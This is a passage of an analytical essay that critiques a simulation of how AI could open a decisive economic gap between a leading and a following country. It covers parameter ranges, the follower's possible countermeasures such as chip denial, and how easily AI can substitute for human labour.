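To open a 100-fold income gap in 20 years from parity, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

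In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but hadn't reached 100-fold. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, although the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A follower in that position might still have many ways to recover.

A longer head start made the gaps wider but didn't change how often they grew. This follows from the equations, because the thresholds don't depend on the head start. The longest head starts also make the leader much richer than the follower before feedback adds anything. With average values and fast investment, a 24-month head start makes it about 7 times as rich, and with the highest values about 55 times.

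### Why these shares are not probabilities

The draws for λx range from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of them are positive. The gap grows whenever λx is positive. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx.

Sytsma writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", and cites the 40% to 60% of runs that reached a 100-fold gap. But nearly all of those runs had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx), which is a strong assumption. About 78% of the draws with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. If only 10% of the draws had had a positive λx, about 13% of all runs would have reached that gap.

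The ranges also determine the share of runs in which the gap shrinks. When λx is negative, about 86% of draws cross the flywheel threshold, but just under half cross the reinvestment threshold. Growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage, so the reinvestment threshold determines whether the gap grows in most cases. About 20% of all draws fall below it, which matches the share of simulated runs in which the gap shrinks. The hardware shortage also explains why only two runs reached a 100-fold gap through the flywheel alone, compared with 80 through reinvestment.

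The top of the range for λx has weak support. Sytsma uses Eth and Davidson's estimates to assume that automation would make software research four times faster. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress matters for technology as a whole and that a quarter of the leader's gain doesn't leak. This gives about 0.5 a year, but a fixed speed-up adds a fixed amount to the gap each year, even though λx is supposed to multiply the gap.

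Suppose the technology gap starts at 0.5, so the leader's technology is 1.6 times as good. If the gap grows by 0.5 each year, the leader's technology is about 245 times as good after ten years. If the gap instead grows exponentially, with λx at 0.5, it is more than 10³² times as good. Davidson and Houlden estimate that physical limits allow software to improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. λx could still be positive, but this calculation gives no reason to expect it to be as high as 0.5.

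The upper end of the range for μ is also high. It represents spending 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, reports that American investment in railways peaked at 2.6% of GDP in 1854. If AI spending also peaked at that share, only about one in eight of the draws with a negative λx would cross the reinvestment threshold.

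### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma reran the cases that had reached a 100-fold gap, but had the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. The follower could choose between two packages of measures. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At medium strength, it cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak versions halve these changes, and the strong versions increase them by half.

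| Package | Strength | 100-fold gaps avoided when λx is positive | 100-fold gaps avoided when λx is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs. "Avoided" means only that the gap was below 100-fold in year 20, so some of these runs might have reached it later. According to Sytsma, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. A typical run without an explosion would therefore count as "avoided" if the gap were delayed by six years.

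Denial may look weak against an intelligence explosion mainly because the package is small compared with the assumed range of λx. Its three versions lower λx by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. With λx spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, these reductions would make it negative in 4%, 8% and 12% of cases, close to the 3%, 6% and 12% in which denial worked. The simulations didn't test anything more drastic, such as sabotage or a treaty to halt research.

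Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The evidence for this is better when λx is positive. Strong denial then avoids about 25% of 100-fold gaps if it starts early, twice as many as if it starts at a fivefold gap. When λx is negative, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, but force matters a great deal. Strong denial that starts at a fivefold gap avoids three times as many 100-fold gaps as weak denial that starts at the same point.

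It's also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such measures. The follower would need to control something the leader couldn't easily replace, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. The model leaves out retaliation and alliances. The leader may instead restrict the follower's access to chips, as the United States does with China, but the simulations don't cover that.

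### Would the feedback stay constant?

In Sytsma's model, the strength of each feedback stays the same for 20 years, no matter how large the gap becomes. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma acknowledges that if the catch-up effect grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large size.

An early lead might level off before it becomes very large. Suppose the income gap, measured as the natural log of the income ratio, grows by 15% of its current size each year, while catching up reduces it by 5% of its square. The gap then levels off at 3, which means the leader is about 20 times as rich. If catching up is three times as strong, the gap levels off at 1, and the leader is only about 2.7 times as rich. According to the report's appendix, feedback could also get stronger over time, for example if more capable AI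 learned more from each use.

A constant λx also leaves out the follower's own progress toward automated research. In the earlier example of two developers four months apart, the gap in methods stopped growing once the follower had automated its research too, provided it had as much compute as the leader. In RAND's model, a positive λx keeps widening the gap after that point.

*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) expects discoveries made with AI to spread quickly, including to America's rivals, leaving the United States only a short time to turn them into a lasting advantage. An economic lead could still grow if knowledge spreads faster than factories and data centres. Sytsma makes a similar point about DeepSeek's R1, which appeared to narrow the gap in capability. Efficient methods like DeepSeek's don't give a follower more data centres, or necessarily lead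 more of its companies to use AI.

But the follower could build and deploy faster than the leader. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies and finds that the United States keeps a stable lead while AI mainly assists people. Once AI produces goods and services independently, China may gradually narrow the gap in output, and under some conditions overtake the United States, by running more AI agents and improving them. This result depends on the paper's assumption that both trends are accelerating in China. In RAND's model, the follower can never overtake because the leader starts ahead and every loop favours it.

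### What if AI can't replace everyone?

The model assumes that AI can do any work a person can, so the millionth AI worker adds as much labour as the first, and a shortage of people never slows the leader down. It counts one AI worker as equal to between 1 and 16 people. The upper figure is for an AI that works 168 hours a week instead of 40 and is about four times as efficient as a person.

In an appendix, Sytsma replaces this assumption with a formula in which AI is an imperfect substitute for people:

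effective labour per person = (1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the amount of AI labour per person, and σ measures how easily AI and human labour can replace each other. According to the appendix, imperfect substitution weakens the feedback while people still do much of the work, but this effect disappears as AI takes over the work.

That reply works only if σ is above 1, as the appendix assumes. Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links uses a value below 1 for substitution between tasks, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* points out. If the same were true of people and AI, the effect would go the other way. The table uses the appendix's formula to show how much effective labour rises when the amount of AI labour rises by 1%:

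| AI labour relative to human labour | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10 times | 0.76% | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 0.91% | 0.01% |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would only double effective labour from the point where human and AI labour are equal. The leader's deployment loop would weaken as it used more AI.

Sytsma defends perfect substitution as part of what AGI means, because an AI that could do everything people do would leave no tasks that still needed people. The disagreement is then about whether and when AI will reach that point.

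Estimates of growth differ widely depending on whether AI replaces some or all human labour. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In the studies it collects where AI replaces only part of human labour, GDP rises by 1% to 45% in total, in most cases over about ten years. If one country gained the full 45% and its rival gained nothing, the first country's income relative to its rival's would rise only 1.45-fold. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. If one country grew at that rate and its rival grew by 2.5% a year, a 100-fold gap would open in about 13 years.

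If the leader kept up the 13% annual growth of Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario for 20 years while the follower grew by 2.5% a year, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's would increase 7-fold. At Bayesian Investor's 30%, it would increase 116-fold.
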